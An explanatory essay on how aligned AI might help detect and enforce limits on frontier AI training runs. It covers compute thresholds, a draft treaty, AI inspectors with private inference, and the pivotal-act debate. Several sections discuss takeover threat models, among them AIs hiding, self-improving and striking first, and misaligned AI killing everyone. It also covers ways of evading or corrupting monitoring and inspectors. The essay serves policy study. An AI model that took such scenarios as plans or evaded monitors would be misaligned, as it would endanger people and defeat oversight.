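# Using aligned AI to detect and deter unauthorized frontier training runs

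## What it takes to police a limit on AI training

A limit on AI training is a rule that caps the amount of computation anyone may use to build an AI model, or places that computation under supervision. Supporters of such a limit fear that a sufficiently advanced AI could escape human control or enable its owner to do enormous harm. One proposal for enforcing the limit is to have the first safe advanced AI systems help governments find hidden computers, check what those computers are doing, and stop anyone who breaks the rule.

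A limit on AI training is still needed after somebody builds an *aligned* AI, meaning one that reliably does what its developers and users legitimately intend, even when nobody checks. Alignment is a property of a particular system, and one company's aligned AI doesn't take chips away from anybody else. A *later developer*, meaning any company, state or group that could build a dangerous AI after the first aligned one exists, may not know how the first team aligned its AI. It may know, but skip the extra work because a rival is close behind. Or it may want an AI that will do what a safe one refuses to do.

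The first team's lead could also be short. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they guess the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These guesses cover only the time others would need to reach today's frontier. The paper says it is unclear how far that frontier is from anything catastrophic.

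Scher and colleagues doubt that the owner of an aligned AI could safely leave latecomers alone and spend its lead on defence, for example by fixing the world's software and stockpiling vaccines. Some weapons, such as biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the tools before the repairs are finished. How much this matters depends on the length of the lead, so slowing later developers can support defence by giving defenders more time.

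A *pivotal act* is a single action, usually by one actor using AI, that stops all other actors from building a dangerous AI. Policing a training limit would be a *pivotal process*, in which many states and institutions achieve the same result through many smaller actions. Some writers argue that no such process can replace a pivotal act.

### Compute, and how to count it

Training a modern AI means repeatedly adjusting the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. *Compute* is the general word for the amount of calculation available or used. Developers get it from AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip from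 the American company Nvidia, so the computing power of a mixed collection of chips is measured in *H100-equivalents*.

Sixteen H100 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform 990 trillion FLOP per second, so together they have a theoretical speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Real training runs never reach that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% use, the sixteen chips perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year.

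A *frontier training run*, at or near the largest scale of its time, is far bigger. A developer would need more than 30,000 H100s at the same 40% use to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. People who want to limit AI often focus on compute because a frontier run needs thousands of working chips for months. Unlike software and ideas, which can be copied for free, chips are expensive physical objects from a concentrated supply chain.

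Compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. The proxy also becomes less reliable over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

### Five steps

Whoever wants to enforce a training limit against an unwilling developer has to do five things:

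1. Find the chips, including those whose owner would rather nobody found them.
2. Learn what the chips are doing. The same hardware that trains a new model also runs finished ones for paying customers (the trade calls this *inference*), so a busy data centre is no evidence of a violation.
3. Decide whether somebody broke a rule. The evidence will often be ambiguous, and governments that distrust each other have to accept the verdict.
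4. Respond, with anything from a diplomatic protest to force, before the forbidden run is complete.
5. Keep all this up for years.

*Verification* means finding chips, learning how they are used and judging the evidence. *Enforcement* is whatever anyone then does to prevent, stop or punish the violation. Time spent on verification leaves less for enforcement, though people tend to discuss the two separately. If a secret run takes 90 days, inspectors notice it after 60, and governments then argue for another 60 about what to do, the developer finishes even though verification worked. Arms controllers call this *breakout*, meaning the completion of a prohibited project before others can stop it.

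Failures also compound across the steps. If each of the first four steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, enforcers would catch and stop only about two-thirds of violations. Real systems should do better than this rough estimate because their sources of information overlap, but enforcement would still have to be unusually reliable, since even a single failure might be one too many with this technology.

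### The thresholds already in law

Several governments have written training thresholds into law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the related safety tests. It also required reports on computing clusters with more capacity than roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

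None of these rules bans training a model because of its size. They require developers to report or to manage risk, and they mostly rely on developers to count their own FLOP and disclose the total honestly. No inspectors look for undeclared chips. The US government has since moved further from mandatory rules. Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause under which the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

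### A draft of a real ban

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the fullest text of a rule that would prohibit some training runs, and it will serve as the running example. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need prior written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² are unrestricted. A separate ceiling of 10²³ applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, since many of those are already public and cannot be recalled.

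| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | Above it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days at 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | about 3 |
| 10²³ | Same draft, for existing models | Ban on further training | about 32 |
| 10²⁴ | Same draft, for new models | Ban | about 325 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Notification, risk management | about 3,250 |
| 10²⁶ | California SB 53; US order of 2023 (rescinded) | Safety framework and incident reports; reports to federal government | about 32,500 |

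The last column shows the drawback of a cautious threshold, which is that inspectors have to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues put the ban slightly below the scale of models such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) to leave a margin for better algorithms. At 2025 prices, 325 H100s cost about $10 million, which a great many companies and every government can afford.

So the draft also regulates the chips. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Countries have 120 days to locate and register all such clusters, must update the register at least every 90 days, and must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The threshold of 16 makes sense for new models because, on the arithmetic above, an unregistered cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. It is less effective for existing models, since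 the same cluster could pass the 10²³ ceiling on further training in about six months. For clusters that small, the draft relies on "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and detect when somebody gathers chips together.

A coalition led by the United States and China would run all this. The two countries would form its Executive Council, which could add members later, and a technical body under the Council would keep the register and the list of approved techniques. The Council would need consensus for every proactive decision, and it would have to approve *challenge inspections*, which are short-notice inspections of sites that another party suspects. As worded, these rules would let either country block an inspection of itself. The drafters rely on each side continuing to use its own satellites and spies as a safeguard, and they argue that no agreement would be viable without both countries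 anyway.

A more awkward mismatch is that Scher and colleagues wrote for a world where nobody knows how to align an advanced AI, and their draft stops everyone, including careful developers. An existing aligned AI could keep working, since the draft permits the use of existing models, but its owner could not build a much larger successor without a special exemption. They also warn that limits on training suffice only if they arrive before anyone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running. After that, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. An AI capable enough to help police the world is probably close to that point, if only because a thief might copy it and retrain the copy. So although the draft is a good guide to how enforcement would work, enforcement would probably require more than it describes.

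The paper describes its numbers as guesses and accepts that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. In November 2025 it considered the agreement technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but it saw no political will to do so.

### Where the politics stands

Since then, the people who build frontier AI have moved further than the governments that would have to act. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 initial signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and endorsements from both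 Anthropic and OpenAI. The number of signatures later passed 1,300.

The signatories asked for the capacity to slow down in case it becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, which probably explains why there are so many of them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained, in remarks that thezvi reprints, that the letter understates the danger and that "security measures" will be of little use against AI that improves itself. The think tank IFP found the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies. Its own version would set thresholds for specified kinds of automated research and encourage any company that crossed one to move chips and staff to safety work or practical applications. AI might still improve much faster than today under that arrangement, so it is far less strict than a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. But IFP also wants the government to fund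 things that any ban would need, including a fully verifiable data centre and better intelligence on other countries' compute.

The White House has shown little interest in limits. In September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, and Trump rejected the idea two days later, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. At the end of the month Trump and a group of AI executives signed an accord on internal and external reviews of the technology, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. The US and China also agreed in September on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A coalition of the kind in the draft would need at least such a channel,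 though the channel does not provide for inspections.

The broadest call so far came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify those risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

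## Proposals: what an aligned AI would do for the enforcers

The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on human inspectors, satellites and spies for policing. Other writers assume that somebody has built an aligned AI and ask how it could help. Their work so far is mostly written proposals, which can show that an arrangement is conceivable and where it might fail, but not that it works.

### A cautious company with a head start

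In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a detailed scenario about an imaginary company, "Magma", that expects to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that can do everything people do to advance science and technology) within a year. Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. He also imagines an agency, "IAIA", that tracks AI projects around the world and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty organisation. Its main asset is its reputation. It hires good people, and governments get used to following its advice.

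If Magma deploys its AI too early, the AI may be misaligned and cause the catastrophe, but if Magma waits too long, somebody less careful will deploy one instead. Karnofsky compares the situation to racing through a minefield in which a single mine endangers all the racers.

In his first phase, nobody yet has an AI that is both transformative and aligned. Magma works mainly on alignment, protects its systems from theft, and seeks deals or even mergers with competitors so that nobody feels rushed. It shares evidence of danger widely but withholds anything that would speed up reckless developers. IAIA monitors the companies, with their permission if it has no legal powers, and presses them to take precautions.

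The second phase begins when Magma can trust some of its powerful AI systems but other developers still pose a threat. Magma then uses those systems to reduce that threat. They patch security holes that a misaligned AI would exploit, search Magma's data for signs of dangerous AI activity, and improve alignment methods, which Magma gives away. If IAIA has the authority, it requires companies to accept "monitor AIs", which check that nobody builds a model above a certain capability without passing safety tests. States that refuse monitoring might lose access to Magma's products, which gives them a reason to accept it. Meanwhile, Magma keeps improving its own AI, hoping that a small lead will compound.

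Karnofsky lists several ways this could fail. Alignment methods might stop working on more capable systems, or reckless developers might outspend careful ones. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even in a world full of safe ones. If milder measures are not enough, he turns to "drastic measures", in which IAIA would recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. Aligned AI might help by developing better surveillance or weapons. His third phase starts once the risk from misaligned AI is very low everywhere, though people could still use aligned AI to seize power.

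Karnofsky also sketches how the rules for global monitoring might come about. Leading companies adopt tests for dangerous AI and promise not to build anything that fails them. Newer companies feel pressure to make the same promise, and governments eventually turn it into regulations and treaties. States then look for violators at home and abroad. Karnofsky points out that the United States already watches other countries for signs of nuclear weapons programmes without asking them. He thinks that reliable monitoring could remove most of the threat, and that partial monitoring could provide more time. Apart from the drastic measures, this is close to what the researcher Andrew Critch calls a pivotal process.

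The scenario makes some generous assumptions. Karnofsky stipulates that Magma and IAIA both mean well and trust each other, and he says reality could be messier. Magma's lead is also generous, since Scher and colleagues guess that the gap between American and Chinese developers is about six months, the very bottom of Karnofsky's range. A foreign government might also see a company that keeps widening its lead, in partnership with Washington, as a threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would respond to a rival's bid for dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic, which may matter because his scenario casts a cautious AI company as the hero.

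### The work itself

An aligned AI could help enforcers find hidden data centres by combining records that mean little separately. For example, a satellite image might show a warehouse with far too much cooling equipment, while a trading company with no obvious customers has imported servers and somebody has signed a large electricity contract nearby. A human analyst can follow up only a limited number of such coincidences. An AI could compare every large electricity customer in a country with every known chip sale, and repeat this every week.

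To help detect unauthorized training runs, an aligned AI needs records from utilities, banks and customs offices, which an uncooperative country has no reason to hand over. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists other ways to find covert projects, including anonymous channels for whistleblowers, intercepted communications, search warrants and sting operations. AI could suggest which building to search, but somebody with legal authority still has to order the search, and in a foreign country that authority may not exist.

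AI could also read code and logs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that international teams visit AI developers to check, among other things, that they run only authorised code. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Even with those tools, the volume of material to check would be a problem. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft on verification between rival states, expects a system to screen millions of computing jobs a day.

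Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If a share *p* of all jobs breaks the rules, the chance that *n* randomly chosen jobs include no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 3,000, that chance is about 5%. So 3,000 clean checks give 95% confidence that no more than one job in a thousand breaks the rules, however many jobs the data centre runs.

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every violation in its sample. Some rules are easy to check, such as whether a model is on an approved list, but others need judgement. For instance, a developer could disguise a forbidden training technique as one on the approved list in Scher and colleagues' draft. A human expert might need hours to work out what an unfamiliar program really does, so a fast and competent AI inspector would help most with these cases. It could also recheck old records as its software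 improves, so a cheater would have to fool future inspectors too.

None of this helps if the developer hides the relevant code, doctors the logs, or moves the work to an organisation not registered as an AI developer. The inspector will also make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000 innocent cases (its *false alarm rate*), a million checks a day would produce about ten false accusations, which people would have to sort out.

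A longer-term job is to design tamper-resistant chips that report how they are used or block forbidden work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a dedicated programme for such mechanisms and a plan for using automated systems in safety research. An aligned AI could plausibly combine the two by doing much of the chip engineering. Nobody knows how hard that engineering is. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, expert estimates for a system that would work between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

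Faster design would not remove the wait for factories or replace the chips that people already own. A rival would also have to believe that the new chip contains no hidden functions. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. If anything, a rival should be more suspicious of a chip designed by a highly capable American AI.

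The monitoring system needs protection, since anyone who corrupts it can hide violations and anyone who breaks into it may find secrets. An AI that is good at finding security holes could test the system by attacking it, both before and after it is installed. According to the same working draft, an ordinary hacker can keep trying after failed attempts, but a state trying to cheat on a treaty unnoticed could be exposed by a single discovered intrusion. However, that state can build a replica of the system and practise on it in private, probably with a capable AI of its own. The equipment also needs physical protection, which software can't provide, and the draft assumes there will be cameras, sensors or vetted guards around it.

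AI might also help rivals reach an agreement in the first place. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes that each side explain its aims to an AI delegate. The delegates would then talk to a neutral AI mediator, which would receive secrets from both sides, keep them confidential, and look for terms that everyone would accept. Another tool would read proposed rules and predict how the parties might abuse them. A good one should catch flaws such as the veto over inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft.

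Forethought concedes that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't available today, and that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. It also warns that tools for confidential agreements would help cartels and coup plotters. More fundamentally, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none, as an analysis in War on the Rocks points out, and the same limit applies to every tool of this kind. If one government would rather race than accept any limit, a better mediator will reveal this sooner but won't produce an agreement.

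### An inspector that forgets

Most of these jobs depend on access, which states refuse partly because inspectors learn more than they need to. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that people notice and remember whatever is around them, whereas engineers can design a program to keep and transmit only what its task requires. Karnofsky had already suggested that rival AI projects might let each other's AI systems watch for danger and report only what is relevant.

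*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) develops the idea in more detail. It starts with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other their wealth. A trusted friend could look at both bank balances and name the richer one. Cryptography can make the comparison without the friend, but it suits exact calculations better than questions about what a messy document means. For those questions, the paper proposes using an AI model in the friend's role.

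One of its examples is a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely. The two agree on a model and a question, the model examines the company's code and database, and only "YES" or "NO" comes out. The same method could serve a training limit if the enforcers add the record-keeping from *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. An American check on a Chinese data centre might then go as follows:

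1. Both governments agree on the AI model, the exact question, the data it may see and the answers it may give. The question could be "Does this training code use any technique that is not on the approved list?"
2. They install the model on a sealed computer inside the data centre, and each side checks that the computer contains the agreed software.
3. During normal operation, devices on the data centre's network cables compute a *hash* of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data but changes if anyone alters them. The Americans receive the hashes, and the Chinese operator keeps the data.
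4. The Americans pick some hashes at random. The operator must load the matching data into the sealed computer, which recomputes the hashes to catch substitutions.
5. The AI reads the data and answers. A separate filter blocks everything except "YES" or "NO".
6. Both governments receive the answer, and technicians erase the computer.

The erasure can also be checked. The working draft suggests filling the entire memory with random noise, then requiring the servers to return randomly chosen pieces of it quickly. If the noise fills all the space, no other data can remain. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their disks.

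Parts of this already exist. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a prototype that runs a language model inside a sealed area of a chip, where outside software cannot read it. They trained the model to resist requests for secrets and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that reveals one. They found negligible leakage across three kinds of task, including questions about a private document, and the model's performance on unrelated tasks fell by less than six percentage points.

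That is useful for hospitals and banks, but less so for the United States and China, because the prototype's users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Duddu and He do not cover attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing or power consumption. Harack likewise considers current methods adequate for commercial models but would not rely on them against a determined great power. He suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The working draft instead proposes that each side bring its own computers to the sealed environment and compare their outputs, so that neither has to trust the other's chips.

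Even one-word answers would still leak information with better hardware. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility in a million, so the parties would have to limit the number of questions as well as their content.

Rehearsal is harder to deal with. A developer who knows the model and the question can test disguised code on a private copy until it outputs "NO". Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this danger for models whose inner workings are public, but would ideally have both parties agree on the prompt. Harack argues that the verifier may need to keep its tests secret for this reason. Drawing each question at random from an agreed pool might be a tolerable compromise, though the pool would have to be very large to prevent rehearsal.

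Both sides also have to trust the AI inspector, and Beijing may not trust an AI that faithfully serves its American developers. Chinese experts would want to examine the model itself, but giving them access would hand a rival the Americans' most capable aligned AI, which it could copy and retrain. The examination might not show whether the model is trustworthy anyway, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques inadequate for reliably verifying the inner workings of frontier systems to other parties. The inspector would therefore probably be an older or smaller model that both countries had studied for some time.

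Such a model would need to be tested to see whether it is good enough. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to check solutions to a simple logical puzzle, and it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. Models have improved greatly since then. A more lasting finding is that models did better when they wrote a program to check the solution. An inspector AI could do the same wherever a rule is precise enough, and both governments could then examine the program.

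A bare "YES" may also fail to persuade anyone who wasn't present. Other governments will want to know what the AI found, and the accused will blame a software error. The working draft therefore calls for an agreed series of further disclosures that ends by establishing whether the cause was a fault or deliberate cheating. Forethought imagines a less restricted auditor that would look through all of an organisation's data, ask for anything that seems to be missing, and report how far it trusts what it saw. Its operators would then delete the data. Such an auditor should detect more than an auditor that answers a single question, but its report would also reveal more.

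The procedure applies only to data centres that the verifier knows about, so even a perfect inspector could clear every declared site in China and miss a forbidden model being trained at an undeclared one.

### Informing governments and acting for them

The AI described so far only informs people. It could also take action itself, and the proposals differ on how far it should go. Nuclear inspections separate reporting from enforcement. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states comply and refers apparent violations to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council. An AI inspector could work within that arrangement without taking over anyone's decisions.

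Karnofsky's monitor AIs might obstruct dangerous systems as well as report them, and he also mentions using AI to interfere with foreign projects. Some hardware detects and prevents a violation at the same time, such as a chip that blocks a forbidden job from running.

An AI with authority to act could respond to a secret run in minutes, whereas governments might still be arguing when the run finishes. But while a false alarm from an AI that only informs might lead to an unnecessary inspection, the same mistake by an AI that acts could shut down an innocent company or start a cyberattack on a nuclear power. Whoever controlled such an AI could also stop everyone else's projects, which comes close to a pivotal act.

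Who delivers the accusation also matters. In *Who Watches?*, a short study of arms-control inspections, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that institutions play a disproportionate part when the parties are adversaries, and took this as a sign that credibility matters. A government might let a respected agency inspect its data centres, but it would be far less likely to let a foreign company's AI switch them off.

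Governments could gain some of the speed and still make the decisions themselves. In the War on the Rocks analysis, the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. They might authorise an AI to suspend a suspicious job for two days while people examine the evidence, because they can restart the job if the AI was wrong. People should still decide whether to launch a missile or a cyberattack, even when delay is harmful, because an attack can't be undone.

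## The argument that monitoring cannot replace a pivotal act

An AI that only informs governments relies on them to stop violations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks nothing this mild can work. *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do), to kill everyone. Several concern what the first team with a safe AGI would have to do to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. The debate that followed took place almost entirely in essays and their comments, and nobody in it ran an experiment, so it is most useful for identifying the facts that matter.

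### No weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's case rests on four premises:

1. Soon after one developer can build a dangerous AI, others can too, and one of them will. He guesses that two years after the leader is able to destroy the world, five more groups will be.
2. Stopping all of them takes great power, because they don't want anyone to stop them and are about as capable as whoever tries.
3. An AI with that much power is not safe merely by being weak. If its builders have aligned it badly, it can kill everyone.
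4. If a milder measure were enough, people could take it now, without AI.

He concludes that there are no *weak pivotal acts*, meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A later edition published by MIRI keeps the argument but uses the term "pivotal use" of AI.

The last two premises apply to different kinds of proposals for stopping all dangerous projects. If people can carry out a proposal themselves, Yudkowsky asks why they haven't already. If they can't, it needs an AI that outperforms them, and such an AI is dangerous unless its builders have solved alignment.

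His usual example of the power required is "burn all GPUs", the chips that most AI developers use. He imagines tiny machines that find and destroy every one. He calls this a mild overestimate of the power needed. He chose it because every pivotal act he knows of is politically unmentionable, and he can truthfully say he isn't proposing this one.

At the other extreme, he imagines GPT-4 posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate, which would not stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later. He doesn't discuss chip registers or AI inspectors there, but the reasoning easily extends to them. Comparing electricity contracts with chip sales is harmless work, and governments could hire clerks to do it today. If that were enough to stop every dangerous project, nobody would need to wait for an aligned AI.

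### When finding the chips is not enough

If monitors find a huge training run in a country that has signed no agreement, the run continues unless somebody stops it, and the discovery might make things worse. In a post about states that stay outside an agreement, MIRI's governance team considers a government that believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone can intervene. Other countries would probably try to sabotage the project. But those that have their own chips and doubt that sabotage will work might abandon the agreement and join the race.

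The team proposes penalties that escalate from sanctions to seizing or disabling the hardware. So the plan still relies on the kind of force that Yudkowsky considers necessary, except that states would apply it instead of an AI, using monitoring to determine where.

Governments might prefer to leave latecomers alone and rely on defence. Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* covers when that would fail. Defence fails if AI makes possible a weapon that is cheap or easy to build in secret, and either attacking with it is easier than defending against it or a small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large disadvantage in resources. To explain the last condition, Tyre imagines two AIs that command fleets of drones and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one needs to keep up. If it needs only a few, people can hold off a more intelligent enemy by outnumbering it.

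Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but making them requires scarce uranium and a complicated process, so only about nine countries have them. Tyre thinks there would be little hope of enforcing a ban if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

He expects conflicts between advanced AIs to meet his conditions. An attacker can choose from every possible weapon and needs only one that works, while the defender has to be ready for all of them. Even if defence has the advantage when the first such AIs appear, the next inventions could shift it to the attacker within months.

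One reader objected that Russia also had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. Tyre adds that German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. He is unsure what to make of these cases, but his best answer is that aggressors usually limit the weapons they use because they want to keep what they conquer. An AI whose only goal is to get rid of its rivals would not have that reason for restraint.

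Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in 2022. According to Seth Herd, Byrnes focuses on misaligned AIs that attack, mainly by setting off a full nuclear exchange, before society has strengthened its defences.

These arguments are reasons not to rely on defence. If anything, they support limiting training, because prevention is the remaining option if defence fails. Tyre himself says a coalition of states could carry out the preventive act. But the limit would then have almost no room for error.

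Herd is more worried about AIs that obey their owners perfectly. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he assumes that alignment works and nobody performs a pivotal act. More and more people and governments then get AIs that can improve themselves. Eventually one owner tells an AI to hide, build robot factories underground or even far from Earth, make itself more intelligent, and strike first. Decent people would hesitate to give that order, so Herd expects the most vicious owner to win.

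The danger rises steeply as more owners have AIs. Suppose each owner has an independent 1% chance per year of ordering an attack. With nine owners, as many as there are nuclear powers, the chance of getting through ten years without an attack is about 40%. With fifty owners, it is below 1%. The 1% is invented, but the pattern holds for any similar figure. Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of AIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely.

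A commenter found this contradictory, because if striking first reliably wins, a well-meaning owner could do it too, and that would be the pivotal act Herd considers so difficult. Herd agreed that both require the same capabilities, but replied that a successful act could still be bloody and that well-meaning people would put it off.

After the discussion he changed his forecast, and now expects the first owners of AGI to attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium on AGI, share the benefits of their own AGI to win over other governments, and use it to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. That is very close to having an aligned AI police a training limit. So if Herd's assumptions hold, the main lesson is that enforcement has to begin before self-improving AIs spread, because an AI that can build its own hidden factories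 won't appear in any chip register.

### Many institutions instead of one

Andrew Critch replied to Yudkowsky the same month, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He agrees that there are no weak pivotal acts, and takes this as a reason for no single institution to attempt a strong one. He argues that a company that plans to burn its competitors' chips will frighten them into trying to act first. It also has to hire people who are willing to ignore property rights and national borders, and its chief executive then has to wonder what they might do to the company.

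Critch wants the same result from a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it in their own jurisdictions, with no single step changing the whole world at once. Critch doesn't predict that this will succeed, and he asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that such a system would be enough.

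In the comments, Yudkowsky asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices, including how it would monitor every computer and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that a plan can sound less frightening simply because it is vague.

He has a point about the immune system, because a device that destroys computers on suspicion is a weapon no matter who installs it. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia.

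The charge of vagueness is weaker against later proposals. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses Yudkowsky's questions by specifying who decides, which chips the parties must declare and how large a training run may be. It also explicitly provides for the use of force to disrupt forbidden projects if necessary.

Commenters on Critch's post also disagreed about whether anyone could build a reliable detector of rogue AI. One argued that an imprecise detector will either shut down computers that aren't running rogue AI or miss some that are, while a precise one needs regular updates to keep up with new AI, and each update gives an attacker a chance to corrupt it. According to this commenter, the only way to avoid that risk is to solve a very hard problem correctly the first time and never change the software again.

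An engineer who writes as anonymousaisafety thought that good design could contain most of the damage from a hack. The engineer proposed that the computers examining suspicious traffic should be able to send only fixed-format alarms to a separate supervising machine, that they should constantly signal that they are still working, and that a person should review every alarm before anyone acts on it. But even a system that nobody hacks will fail if its detection method is poor, and the engineer doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour.

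A training limit has the advantage that it can be defined by the number of FLOP in a training run, whereas deciding whether a program is a rogue AI requires interpretation. The number of FLOP may still be hard to measure in somebody else's data centre.

Critch also calls a process safer than an act. Another commenter noted that this could mean either that the process is less likely to cause harm itself or that it leads to less harm overall. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests for the virus, which made it less likely that a test would harm anyone, but the lack of testing did much more harm. A slow international process might likewise be less likely to cause a catastrophe but more likely to be too late to prevent one. Scher and colleagues' draft is vulnerable to such delay because of its consensus rule.

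The disagreement is partly about the definition of "pivotal act". If the term covers anything that ends the danger, then a well-enforced treaty is a pivotal act, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* uses the term "AI defense system" instead of "pivotal act", which leaves open what form the protection takes. On this view, any such system requires someone to align an AI that is capable enough to be useful in it.

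### Does the AI have to be dangerous?

If a team really has aligned a very powerful AI, its power is no longer the problem. The AI could monitor the world's chips or burn them, and Critch's worries about putting one institution in charge would matter more than Yudkowsky's worries about misalignment.

But the team has to know that its alignment worked, and the two jobs differ in how well it can test this. Yudkowsky points out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs. The AI would have to succeed the first time, in circumstances very unlike its training. An AI inspector can practise on thousands of past cases with known answers, and its supervisors can correct its mistakes.

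In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects early transformative AI systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large collaborations to do even ambitious projects. He expects many people to be involved at first. He also thinks AI will become very useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, which Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts.

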